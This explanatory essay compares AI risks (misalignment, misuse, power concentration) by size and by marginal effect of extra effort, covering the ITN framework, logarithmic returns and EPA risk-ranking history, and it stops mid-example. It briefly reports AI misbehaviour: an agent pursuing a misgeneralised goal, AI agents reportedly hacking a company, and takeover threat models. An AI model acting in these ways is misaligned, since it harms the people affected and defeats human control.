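# Choosing which AI risk to work on: the size of a risk versus how much extra effort reduces it

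## Size of a risk and marginal reduction of a risk

People who want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose which to work on, because money and time that go to one can't go to another. A foundation with a million dollars to give, or a researcher planning the next five years, could work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals nobody meant them to have), misuse (people using AI as a weapon) or power concentration (small groups using AI to gain control over everyone else). The largest risk may not be the one that extra effort reduces most. It may be very hard to reduce, other people may be about to deal with it anyway, or so many people may already be working on it that one more adds little.

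*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good), describes how attention has shifted over the past few years from AI systems taking control to humans concentrating power. Its writer wants to know what to work on next and ends up unsure how far to follow the shift.

### The three risks

Misalignment is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. After researchers moved the coin, the agent kept heading for the old spot. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks from power-seeking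 AI systems* that, at worst, much more capable systems would seek power to pursue such goals and would take control from humans, an outcome known in the field as AI takeover.

Misuse is the risk that people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they can find flaws in software and write malicious code. In such cases the system does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user's goals.

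Power concentration is the risk that AI lets a small group of people gain unchecked control over everyone else. Large undertakings, including coups, now need the cooperation of many people. Rose Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that a group with a big enough AI workforce could act without that cooperation. She distinguishes this risk from AI takeover because humans still hold the power in her scenarios.

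The size of a risk depends on where one draws its borders, which is partly a matter of convention. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the 2026 hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "misalignment incident". Anyone who estimates the size of misalignment therefore has to decide whether to count such incidents or only takeover. Power concentration is defined even more loosely. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some people who worry about it have a single ruler in mind and others thousands of people with unchecked power, and some see no meaningful difference between a takeover by humans and one by AI. It is easy to make an unfair comparison by taking the size of a risk from a broad definition and the number of people working on it from a narrow one. Plenty of people in governments,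 courts and universities resist concentrated power in general, as Hadshar points out, while very few work on the extreme kind that AI could bring about.

### Total risk and marginal risk reduction

The size of a risk, or total risk, is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, before any extra effort to reduce it. A one in ten chance of a million deaths is the same size as a one in a hundred chance of ten million deaths, since each comes to 100,000 expected deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood-weighted impact and takes it from the international risk management standard ISO 31000.

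Marginal risk reduction is the fall in risk caused by one more unit of effort, such as a person-year or a million dollars. It can differ greatly from total risk. For example, suppose a town's river may flood and its old houses may catch fire. A flood has a 20% chance of happening in the next ten years and would do $10 million of damage, so its total risk is $2 million. The total risk from fires, calculated the same way, is $200,000. Three hundred volunteers are raising the river bank, and three are fitting smoke alarms. A newcomer with some free weekends wants to know which crew to join.

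Suppose that doubling the number of people working on the river bank or on smoke alarms would remove a tenth of the flood or fire risk, respectively. Then 300 more people on the bank would save the town $200,000 in expected damage, or about $670 each. Three more people on the alarms would save $20,000, or about $6,700 each. A newcomer would therefore do about ten times as much good by fitting alarms, even though the flood risk is ten times larger.

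The difference in this case comes from crowdedness, the amount of effort an area already receives (the opposite of neglectedness). The river bank is a hundred times as crowded as the alarms. The two dangers are equally tractable, where tractability means the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort, here a doubling, would be expected to solve. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which people who call a problem tractable often mean that one more person could get a lot done on it. A newcomer would get much less done on the flood than on the fires, because doubling a crew of 300 takes 300 people.

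Before buying a drill, the newcomer should also check the counterfactual baseline, which is what would happen to the risk without the extra effort. The newcomer's contribution is the difference from that baseline. If the fire service has already arranged to fit all the alarms next week, fitting them this weekend protects the houses for only a few extra days, and the $6,700 figure is far too high.

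Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge AI risks in a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments keep up their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. That is a sensible way to estimate how large a risk is. But a funder deciding on the next grant needs to consider what would happen without that grant, including any measures that governments, companies and other funders would still add. If they would add a lot, the risk without the grant would be lower than under business as usual, and some of what the grant seems to achieve would have happened anyway.

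### Percentage points and proportions

Suppose one project lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and another lowers the probability of a different catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The absolute reduction is one percentage point in both cases, but the first project removes 5% of its risk and the second removes half.

Two projects that lower the probability of equally bad catastrophes by the same number of percentage points do the same amount of good, even if one removes a larger share of its risk. Suppose one project lowers a risk from 20% to 19%, and another lowers a different risk from 2% to 1%. The second may seem more successful because it halves its risk, but across a hundred equally likely futures, each project prevents one catastrophe.

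Cutting two risks by the same proportion, on the other hand, can reduce them by very different amounts. A tenth off a 20% risk is two percentage points, while a tenth off a 2% risk is a fifth of a point. Size therefore still matters to somebody who cares only about marginal reduction, because tractability is a share of a problem, and the same share of a larger problem is worth more. In the town, a tenth of the flood risk was worth ten times as much as a tenth of the fire risk, but a hundredfold difference in crowding outweighed that.

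Reductions in percentage points are directly comparable only when the outcomes are equally bad. If one catastrophe would be ten times worse than another, lowering its probability by one point is worth as much as lowering the other's by ten. Larger risks also have more room to fall, since a 2% risk can drop by at most two points while a 20% risk could drop by ten. When Saeri and colleagues compared business as usual with a scenario of pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, experts' estimates tended to fall by more points for the larger risks. They warn that they cannot tell from their survey whether this is because the experts believe those risks are more tractable or merely because larger risks have more room to fall.

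### The value of a field and the value of the next person in it

Within a single field, the total value of the work also differs from what one more person would add. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of a field in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value and the next person would produce 5. That person should base their decision on the 5 units they would add, rather than on the field's total of 10,000 or its average of 10. Such a drop is usually due to diminishing returns. People tend to take up the best opportunities first, so each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before.

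A field can therefore warrant most of the world's effort on AI risks even when the next person should work on something else. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 people working on AI risks, 700 should work on misalignment and 100 on power concentration, but 800 and 20 actually do (all four figures are invented). Misalignment is by far the more important field in the sense that it should have seven times as many people, but the next person should go to power concentration. Someone who says that misalignment is the top priority may therefore agree with someone who says that newcomers should work on something else, since the first is talking about the whole allocation and the second about the next step. According to the forum post about shifting priorities, more people now work on alignment, which is some reason to think further work there is less useful than it used to be.

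*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* cautions that diminishing returns do not guarantee that the emptier field is the better choice. They describe how returns change within one field, not how high those returns were to begin with. In the example of the 1,000 people, the next person adds 5 units. If the first person to enter an empty field would add only 3, the crowded field is still the better choice.

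The neglect of power concentration may not be enough reason to work on it. Hadshar ranks it among the world's most pressing problems and finds it badly neglected, but for now she advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. So few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works, she argues, and clumsy efforts could backfire, for instance by giving ideas to people who want power. She thinks working on it is probably the best option available to someone well placed to help. The marginal value of work on a risk can therefore depend on who does it, which an estimate of the risk's size does not show.

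Greater difficulty can also increase how much effort humanity should put into a problem while weakening an individual's reason to start work on it now. *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it* (Wiblin, 2017) illustrates this with two imaginary people who disagree about the same grave risk. Person A believes that the first hundred extra people would accomplish everything that can be done, so the 101st would be redundant. Person B believes that each extra person would achieve only a tenth as much as A thinks, but that the 101st would be almost as useful as the first. If enough is at stake, B should want humanity to put far more into the problem than A does, about 10,000 times as much in Wiblin's example. But A has the stronger reason to start work on it tomorrow, at least as long as everyone else stays where they are. A comment below the post points out that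 if hundreds of other people are sure to arrive soon, they will finish A's easy problem by themselves, and it then makes more sense for B to join than for A.

The marginal value of extra effort applies only to small additions. A foundation that is about to double a field's budget has to estimate the total effect of moving from the current level of effort to the new one. Multiplying the value of the next dollar by the number of dollars it plans to spend would overstate that effect, because returns will fall as it spends.

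### Three positions and what divides them

People disagree about how to choose which AI risk to work on. Some favor starting with the largest risk. Others favor working where an extra person or dollar would reduce risk the most, which they commonly estimate from each problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness (the *ITN framework*). A third group prefers to compare specific projects, whichever risk they address, rather than rank the risks.

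How much these positions differ in practice depends on three questions. The first is whether doubling the effort would remove a much larger share of some AI risks than of others (tractability). The second is how much of each risk governments, companies and other funders would remove without extra help (the baseline). The third is how much effort each area already receives and how fast returns fall as more arrives (crowding). If every risk were the same on all three, removing a tenth of the largest risk would take no more effort than removing a tenth of any other, so someone looking for the greatest marginal reduction would also choose the largest risk.

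## The case for working on the largest risk first

People who would start with the largest AI risk can accept that tractability, the baseline and crowding also affect what one more person achieves. They can still think size is the best guide available, because estimates of the other three are so poor. Some go further and think AI takeover is so likely that hardly anything else is worth working on.

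### What risk managers do

Risk managers commonly rank dangers by size. Safety engineers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, which puts the worst hazards in the same corner. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the grid can help engineers decide which problems to treat first and which to set aside for now. It has no axis for the cost or difficulty of treatment.

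The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies much the same rule to AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. Under the framework, an organisation should give the risks it judges highest the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment. If a system poses catastrophic risks, its developers should stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks. In the framework's list of tasks, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations begin by measuring their most significant risks, but they decide which to treat first by considering "available resources or methods" as well as impact and likelihood.

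ISO 31000 gives less support to ranking risks purely by size. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) asks an organisation to decide in advance how much risk of each type it will accept. The organisation then estimates each risk, given how well its existing controls work, and compares the result with those criteria to see where it needs to do more. When it chooses what to do, it balances the benefits of each option against the cost and effort. If no option would change a risk enough, it records the risk and keeps it under review. ISO does not tell organisations to divide their effort in proportion to size, so an organisation could follow all these steps and still spend very little on its largest risk if nothing it could do would help.

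NIST and ISO are also advising organisations on the risks of their own activities. A company that develops an AI system is responsible for that system's worst hazard and can't leave it to somebody else, whereas a foundation choosing among AI risks often can. The standards therefore show that size is a sensible way to sort a long list of hazards, but not where an outsider's next million dollars would do the most good.

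### Size as a guide when little else is known

Estimating the size of a risk takes one forecast, but estimating how much extra effort would reduce it takes two, one with the effort and one without. The difference between the two forecasts is usually tiny compared with the uncertainty in each. Someone might put the chance of AI takeover between 5% and 30% and have no idea whether ten more researchers would lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point, leave it unchanged or even raise it. Saeri and colleagues had the same difficulty in their survey.

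A donor who knows nothing about tractability has no reason to expect it to be higher for one risk than for another, so they should treat it as equal across risks. If the risks are also equally crowded, the donor should fund the largest one.

Ranking by size can also give the right answer when the other factors differ, as long as size differs more. If one risk is a hundred times as large as another, and the smaller one's combined advantage in tractability and crowding is at most tenfold, extra effort on the larger risk still does at least ten times as much good. In the town with the river and the old houses, crowding differed more than size did, so ranking by size gave the wrong answer.

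Nobody can measure the size of AI risks well either, which is a problem for anyone who relies on size. NIST warns that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure these risks, and that some may be dormant now and grow as systems change. It adds that being unable to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low. But people can roughly measure how crowded the work on each risk is by counting organisations' staff and budgets. Someone who relies on size because tractability is unknown therefore still has no good reason to ignore how many people already work on each risk.

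A larger risk can also be reduced by more. This is a good reason to drop very small risks from the list without studying how tractable they are, but a weaker reason to prefer the largest of several substantial risks. A researcher might lower a risk by a thousandth of a percentage point over a whole career, and both a 2% risk and a 20% risk are large enough to allow that. The size of the risk might limit what a government can achieve if it plans to spend tens of billions of dollars.

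### If AI takeover is very likely

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a misaligned superintelligence could take power from humans permanently and would plausibly kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They accept that AI could also bring economic upheaval, war, biological attacks or extreme concentrations of power, but argue that humanity could probably survive those.

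They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They call that unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Expert opinion is more divided than the 10% figure might suggest. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most did not.

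Some forecasters are far more worried. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on humans under current conditions. He thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China agreed to his proposed slowdown, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

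A high probability of AI takeover increases the total risk and makes work on every other risk less valuable, since preventing a human coup achieves little if AI systems take control anyway.

The second effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of takeover, and let q be the chance of some other catastrophe if takeover doesn't happen. If either would destroy everything of value, the expected value of the future is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − q). Lowering p by one percentage point is then worth (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as much as lowering q by one point. If the other catastrophe would destroy only a share L of the future's value, the ratio becomes (1 − Lq)/(L(1 − p)). The table gives the results when q is 10%.

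| Chance of AI takeover | Value of a point off takeover, if the other catastrophe is equally bad | Value of a point off takeover, if the other catastrophe is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | about 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 99% | 90 | 990 |

If the chance of AI takeover is 50%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth less than twice as much as reducing an equally bad risk by one point, and a tenfold difference in crowding would easily outweigh that. The chance of takeover has to be about 90% or higher before it alone makes other risks look minor. But if the other catastrophe is a tenth as bad, reducing takeover risk is worth much more even when the chance of takeover is 10%. At moderate odds, the argument therefore depends mainly on Scher and colleagues' claim that humanity could recover from everything else.

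That claim is easiest to dispute for power concentration. A ruler whose police and soldiers are obedient machines might never lose power. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, ends with either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The middle column of the table is for readers who think a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as takeover, and takeover has a much smaller lead there.

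High odds of takeover can also be a reason to work on something else. If takeover is 90% likely because nobody knows how to prevent it, one more researcher may barely change the odds. Scher and colleagues themselves think alignment is too hard, and research on it too immature, for developers to solve it in time. So they propose that the United States and China lead an international halt to progress towards superintelligence, though they admit that the political will for one does not yet exist. In effect, they pick the risk for its size and then look for a remedy that might work. They add that a halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people who doubt the takeover argument may still have reason to support a halt.

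William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, concedes part of this argument even though he wants more people to work on neglected areas. He accepts that at least his first two arguments might seem very weak to someone who thinks takeover is very likely, because to them reducing takeover is "essentially the only thing that matters". He also reports that a number of people who think takeover is much more likely than he does agree with him to varying degrees. He doesn't give their estimates, so it is hard to know how much weight their agreement deserves. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 50% can agree with him quite easily, but someone who puts it at 99% would need to believe that the neglected areas are enormously easier to improve.

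### What a whole society should cover

A donor can ignore a huge risk if other people are dealing with it, but a society has nobody else to leave it to. There is a good argument that a society should divide its effort among risks in proportion to their size.

In the town, doubling either crew removes the same share of the risk it works on, so the value of the next volunteer is roughly proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. If the mayor could reassign all 303 volunteers, she would move them until the next person was equally useful on either job. That happens when the numbers are proportional to the sizes of the risks, with about 275 people on the river bank and 28 on the alarms. So if each doubling of effort removes the same share of any risk, a planner who controls all the effort should give the largest risk the largest share while also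 working on the smaller ones.

The newcomer with free weekends faces a different choice, because the other volunteers stay where they are. The town has put too large a share of its effort into its largest risk, with 300 people on the bank rather than 275, and the newcomer can help correct that by working on a smaller one. A government, or a foundation that supplies most of a field's money, is often more like the mayor, while someone choosing a job is nearly always more like the newcomer.

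Newcomers can still choose badly if they all reason the same way. If a thousand people each decide that the largest risk is crowded and work on something else, the first few may be right to leave, but together they could leave the largest risk short of people. Anyone who chooses by crowding therefore has to keep checking where others are going, whereas a society that divides its effort according to the size of each risk has a stable target to return to.

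### The dispute at the US Environmental Protection Agency

American regulators argued about ranking risks by size long before anyone applied the rule to AI. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to welfare, such as the effects of acid rain on statues, and counted only the risk that would remain after the controls already required by law. Davies recalls in *Comparing Environmental Risks* that their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), was so unusual that someone at a meeting in the administrator's office suggested sending it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper with no author's name.

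The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk, the staff found. According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia entry, the staff considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively large risks and hazardous waste sites a relatively small one, while polls showed that the public thought the opposite. The staff's rankings were rough because their data were incomplete and their methods were new, but they identified global warming as a large problem that was getting little attention. They found this by comparing the size of each risk with the effort going into it, since a ranking by size alone would not have shown which risks were getting little attention.

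The agency's next administrator, William Reilly, asked its Science Advisory Board to review the work. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers warned that society would face needlessly high risks if it spent limited resources on lower-priority problems. The committee recommended that EPA target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", and also that it direct its budget, where the law allowed, to the problems posing the most serious risks. The first recommendation ranks problems by marginal reduction and the second by size, and the committee didn't choose clearly between them. A large problem with no good remedy would come low on the first ranking and high on the second. The committee seems to have assumed that the two rankings would mostly agree.

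Reilly used the committee's report to start a national debate. The editor of EPA Journal (1991) asked whether Congress and the agency should use comparisons of risk as their standard, and whether anyone knew enough to do so. Supporters, whose case *Worst Things First* examines, wanted regulators to set priorities more calmly and rationally instead of lurching from one crisis to the next. They had good reason to complain about how the agency worked at the time. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed the difficulty of setting priorities objectively on detailed laws, political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

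Critics made their case at a conference in Annapolis in November 1992, and Finkel and Golding (1994) published the papers in *Worst things first*. One objection was that risk assessment had surprising limitations as a tool for fine-tuning policy. Others thought the agency was asking too narrow a question. Bullard (1994), in *Unequal Environmental Protection*, wanted agencies to include environmental justice in their decisions, so that they would consider who bears a risk as well as how large it is. A fairly small risk might then come first because it falls on people who already live with many other risks.

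*Unfinished Business* itself noted a problem with ranking by the risk that remains. It said the agency wasn't necessarily wrong to concentrate on low-risk problems, because in some cases its attention was what kept the risks low. If an agency moved inspectors from a smaller risk to a larger one, the smaller one might grow again. The same could happen with AI misuse if developers' safeguards are now holding it down. The low remaining risk would be a reason not to add much effort, but a poor reason to take the existing effort away.

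Health economists have had a similar dispute about diseases, and Wiseman and Mooney took it up in 1998. A disease's burden is the amount of health it takes from a population, which analysts can count in years of healthy life lost. Supporters of ranking diseases by burden argue that it shows where people lose the most health, including from illnesses that attract little notice. Opponents argue that a health service has to choose between treatments, and a disease's burden doesn't show how much health any treatment would add. Suppose one disease takes a million years of healthy life from a country and has no treatment, while another takes 20,000 and has a cheap vaccine that half the children haven't had. The next dollar for treatment should go to the vaccine.

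A research funder might well spend its next dollar on an untreatable disease, since a discovery there could be worth much more than one about a treatable disease. Much work on AI risks is also research, with no proven solution to fund, so the size of a problem is probably a better guide for this work than for a health service buying vaccines.

### How the borders of a category change its size

How broadly a risk is defined affects both its size and its rank. The risk from AI is larger than the risk from language models because AI includes language models. The risk from computers is larger still, but few people would conclude that they should work on it.

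The ranking of the three AI risks also depends on how they are grouped. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse 6% and power concentration 5%, and suppose for simplicity that the catastrophes are equally bad and can't happen together. Misalignment comes first. But if someone combined misuse and power concentration into "people using AI against other people", that category would come first, with an 11% chance. If they instead split misalignment into four routes to takeover with a 2.5% chance each, misuse would come first. Neither change in grouping affects the underlying danger or how much good any particular piece of work would do.

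Some catastrophes also fit into more than one category. If a misaligned AI system killed people with an engineered virus, an analyst could count the deaths under AI or under biological risk. Counting them under both would make each risk look larger without making either more worth working on.

The best reply is that some ways of grouping risks are less arbitrary than others. A category is useful if the same work would reduce most of the risks in it. A reliable way to give AI systems the goals their developers intend would help prevent AI takeover by cyberattack, by virus and by manipulation, so it makes sense to count these as one risk. Counting them separately would hide how much such a method could achieve. "Computer risk" fails this test because hardly any single piece of work would reduce both AI takeover and risks such as faulty software in hospital equipment.

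This answers the objection, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made ranking by size attractive. Drawing the borders between risks requires knowing which work would reduce which dangers, and therefore something about what is tractable. The borders also depend on the work being considered. Misalignment is a natural category for somebody studying how to train AI systems safely. Somebody campaigning for an international halt would naturally use a wider category, because a halt would also reduce misuse and other dangers, so the two could use different lists of risks and both be right.

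The argument from very high odds of takeover is less exposed to the objection. Dividing takeover into a hundred routes doesn't lower the total chance of takeover. If that chance is 90%, work on the other risks could help in only one future in ten, however anyone labels those risks.

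## The case for working where extra effort removes the most risk

Suppose a million dollars would prevent more expected harm from misuse than from misalignment. A donor who spends it on misalignment because that is the larger risk leaves people in more danger than necessary. Most people who favor working on the largest risk would accept this, but they doubt that anyone can estimate the effect of one grant well enough to act on the estimate.

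The ITN framework makes the estimate easier by splitting it into importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### From a checklist to a formula

The framework began as an informal checklist. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Holden Karnofsky explains how he and his colleagues at the charity evaluator GiveWell used it to choose among areas of American policy. They asked how much benefit a political victory would bring, how likely it was, and how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals.

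Karnofsky admits that importance, tractability and neglectedness overlap. Estimating how much good a victory would do requires some idea of which victories are possible, and a cause looks more winnable if existing campaigns have left gaps. Scoring the three separately may therefore count the same advantage twice. He and his colleagues could tell enormously important areas from unimportant ones, but could not make much finer distinctions. So they looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did fairly well on the others.

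Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, set out a version without the overlap in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*. He started with the quantity a donor wants to know, the good done per extra unit of work, and split it into three fractions:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra dollar)

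The share solved is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. The proportional increase in effort cancels in the same way between the second and the third, which leaves only the good done per extra dollar.

For example, imagine a health programme with a budget of $5 million. Solving each 1% of the problem saves 50 lives, and each 1% increase in effort solves another 0.2% of the problem. An extra $50,000 is a 1% increase, so it saves 50 × 0.2 = 10 lives, or one life for every $5,000.

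The first fraction measures the problem's size, which the framework calls importance or scale. The second measures tractability. The third measures neglectedness, because it always equals one divided by the effort already going in. Adding one dollar to a budget of N dollars, for instance, is a proportional increase of 1/N.

The value of extra work on a risk depends on the risk's size, how easy it is to reduce, and how many people already work on it. If one risk is four times as large as another and the other two factors are equal, an extra person removes four times as much risk by working on the larger one. If four times as many people already work on the larger risk, that advantage disappears. Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any of them can make work on a problem pointless. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't spend an hour helping a bee, even if it were easy and nobody else were doing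 it, because so little is at stake. He also wouldn't work on a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful and which almost nobody is trying to build, because it seems impossible.

The formula holds for every problem because it only multiplies and divides by the same quantities. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the formula is therefore free of assumptions, but uninformative about future work until someone adds assumptions. The formula's main benefit is that it replaces one very hard estimate with three that people can make and criticise separately.

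Cotton-Barratt had reached much the same formula two years earlier by a different argument. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) compares spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and z the total resources people have already spent on the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumed that one more dollar has a chance k/z of producing the solution this year, where k is a constant that reflects how hard the problem is. The dollar is then worth kB/z. B corresponds to scale, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness.

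He hadn't set out to reproduce Karnofsky's checklist, and he took the match as some evidence that the checklist was robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because anyone can split a marginal value into these three parts. The argument depends more on the assumption that the chance of success falls in proportion to 1/z, which needs its own defence.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a variant for quick estimates in fields with other funders, and he tries it on nuclear fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. He multiplies the benefit by the chance of success, then divides by annual spending and by the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6), which gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. These numbers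 are rough, and he recommends getting better ones before acting on them, but a return of 22 to 1 is high enough to justify looking for them.

### Scoring problems

80,000 Hours adopted Cotton-Barratt's approach in its career advice. Until early 2017 it scored tractability, which it calls solvability, by qualitative judgement. It then switched to estimating the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which it thought might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where progress is slow.

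80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses logarithmic scales on which two extra points always mean a tenfold difference. These scales are convenient because the raw numbers vary so much. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health, but under $100 million on tackling factory farming. Adding the scores for the three factors has the same effect as multiplying the factors themselves.

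| Factor | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 16 | Solving the problem would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points |
| Scale | 14 | Solving it would lower that risk by 1 point |
| Solvability | 6 | Doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem |
| Solvability | 4 | Doubling the effort would solve 1% |
| Neglectedness | 10 | Ten people work on the problem full time |
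| Neglectedness | 6 | A thousand people do |

A problem with scores of 16, 6 and 6 totals 28. Doubling the thousand people working on it would remove a tenth of 10 points, or one point, which is a thousandth of a point for each added person. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure for a total of 28, though it recommends using the scores to compare problems rather than to estimate anyone's impact.

80,000 Hours usually scores a problem's neglectedness by counting only the people who work on it deliberately. It accounts for everyone else's work in the solvability score, reasoning that doubling the deliberate work will solve less if others have already tried many of the promising approaches. Courts and governments already do work related to power concentration, so someone who counts only the specialists should expect doubling their number to achieve less than it would without that other work.

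### Why people often assume logarithmic returns

Estimating what one more person would add from the effect of doubling the number of people working on a risk requires an assumption about how returns fall as people join. If a thousand people work on a risk, doubling them means adding another thousand, and the first of these may achieve much more than the last. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling achieves the same amount, so going from 10 people to 20 does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

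One argument for working where extra effort removes the most risk relies on our not knowing how hard a problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people only have to solve once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, and that any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows that amount, even to within a factor of ten.

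Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years to solve, and we have no reason to favour any part of that range. It is then natural to give each tenfold step the same probability, here 25%. Going from 10 person-years to 100 has a 25% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes a thousand times as much work. Each doubling has a chance of about 7.5%, wherever it starts. Judged before any work begins, the chance that one more person-year after the first z will solve the problem is therefore proportional to 1/z, which is the assumption behind the kB/z formula.

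If people have spent 1,000 person-years on the problem without solving it, the remaining possibilities for its difficulty range from 1,000 to 100,000 person-years, and the next doubling of effort has about a 15% chance of success. A long record of failure could therefore make the next doubling look more promising than the early ones did. But this is only because the example assumes that the problem can be solved within 100,000 person-years. Someone who suspects that it is impossible should become more pessimistic as the failures accumulate.

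The logarithmic returns in this argument are averages over possible outcomes. In practice, work on such a problem would produce no benefit for a long time, then all of it at once.

A separate argument covers fields that contain many problems, where the returns themselves can be roughly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with about as many problems at each level of difficulty, from very easy to very hard, in which the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten problems might take one person-year each, or 10 in total. The next ten would take 100 person-years in total, and the ten after that 1,000. Each set of ten brings about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

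Cotton-Barratt finds that the pattern depends little on how people choose their problems. It appears if they always pick the problem with the highest ratio of benefit to effort, and it roughly holds even if they know nothing about the problems and spread their effort equally over them. He tested the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work should achieve half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000, but in the spreadsheet its value fell by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

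Evidence from real fields fits the assumption of logarithmic returns but is inconclusive. In a 2015 post, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists were making first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly flat despite exponentially growing spending, although Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have causes other than the easy discoveries running out. Neither example measures the reduction of a risk, and the number of first-rate discoveries is only a rough measure of scientific progress.

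The assumption also fails in some predictable cases. A project to end an epidemic with a new vaccine has to manufacture and ship the vaccine as well as discover it, so doubling a budget of a few thousand dollars would not bring the end any closer. Some work has increasing returns, at least for a while. The argument about fields with many problems breaks down at the beginning and end of a field, and Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. With square-root returns, each further person still adds less than the one before, but the decline is slower, so crowding matters less. Work on extreme power concentration is young enough that it could plausibly have square-root returns.

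So logarithmic returns are best treated as a starting point for someone who knows little about a field. Anyone who knows which projects need funding, and what they would achieve, should use that knowledge instead.

### An example with two risks

With logarithmic returns, the formula becomes simple enough to work out on the back of an envelope. Let S be the size of a risk in percentage points, N the number of people working on it, and T the share of it that a doubling of those people would remove. One more person then removes approximately

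S × T / (N × ln 2)

percentage points, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69.

The ln 2 is there because the next person achieves more than the average person in a doubling. In the town with the river, 300 more volunteers on the bank would save an average of about $670 each. Under logarithmic returns, the first would save about $960 and the last about $480. Leaving out the ln 2 would lower the estimate for every risk by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change which risk ranks first.

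Suppose two risks, A and B, would be equally bad if they happened. Risk A has a probability of 20%, and 1,000 people work on it. Risk B has a probability of 5%, and 20 people work on it. Doubling the effort on either risk would cut its probability by a tenth (all the figures are invented).

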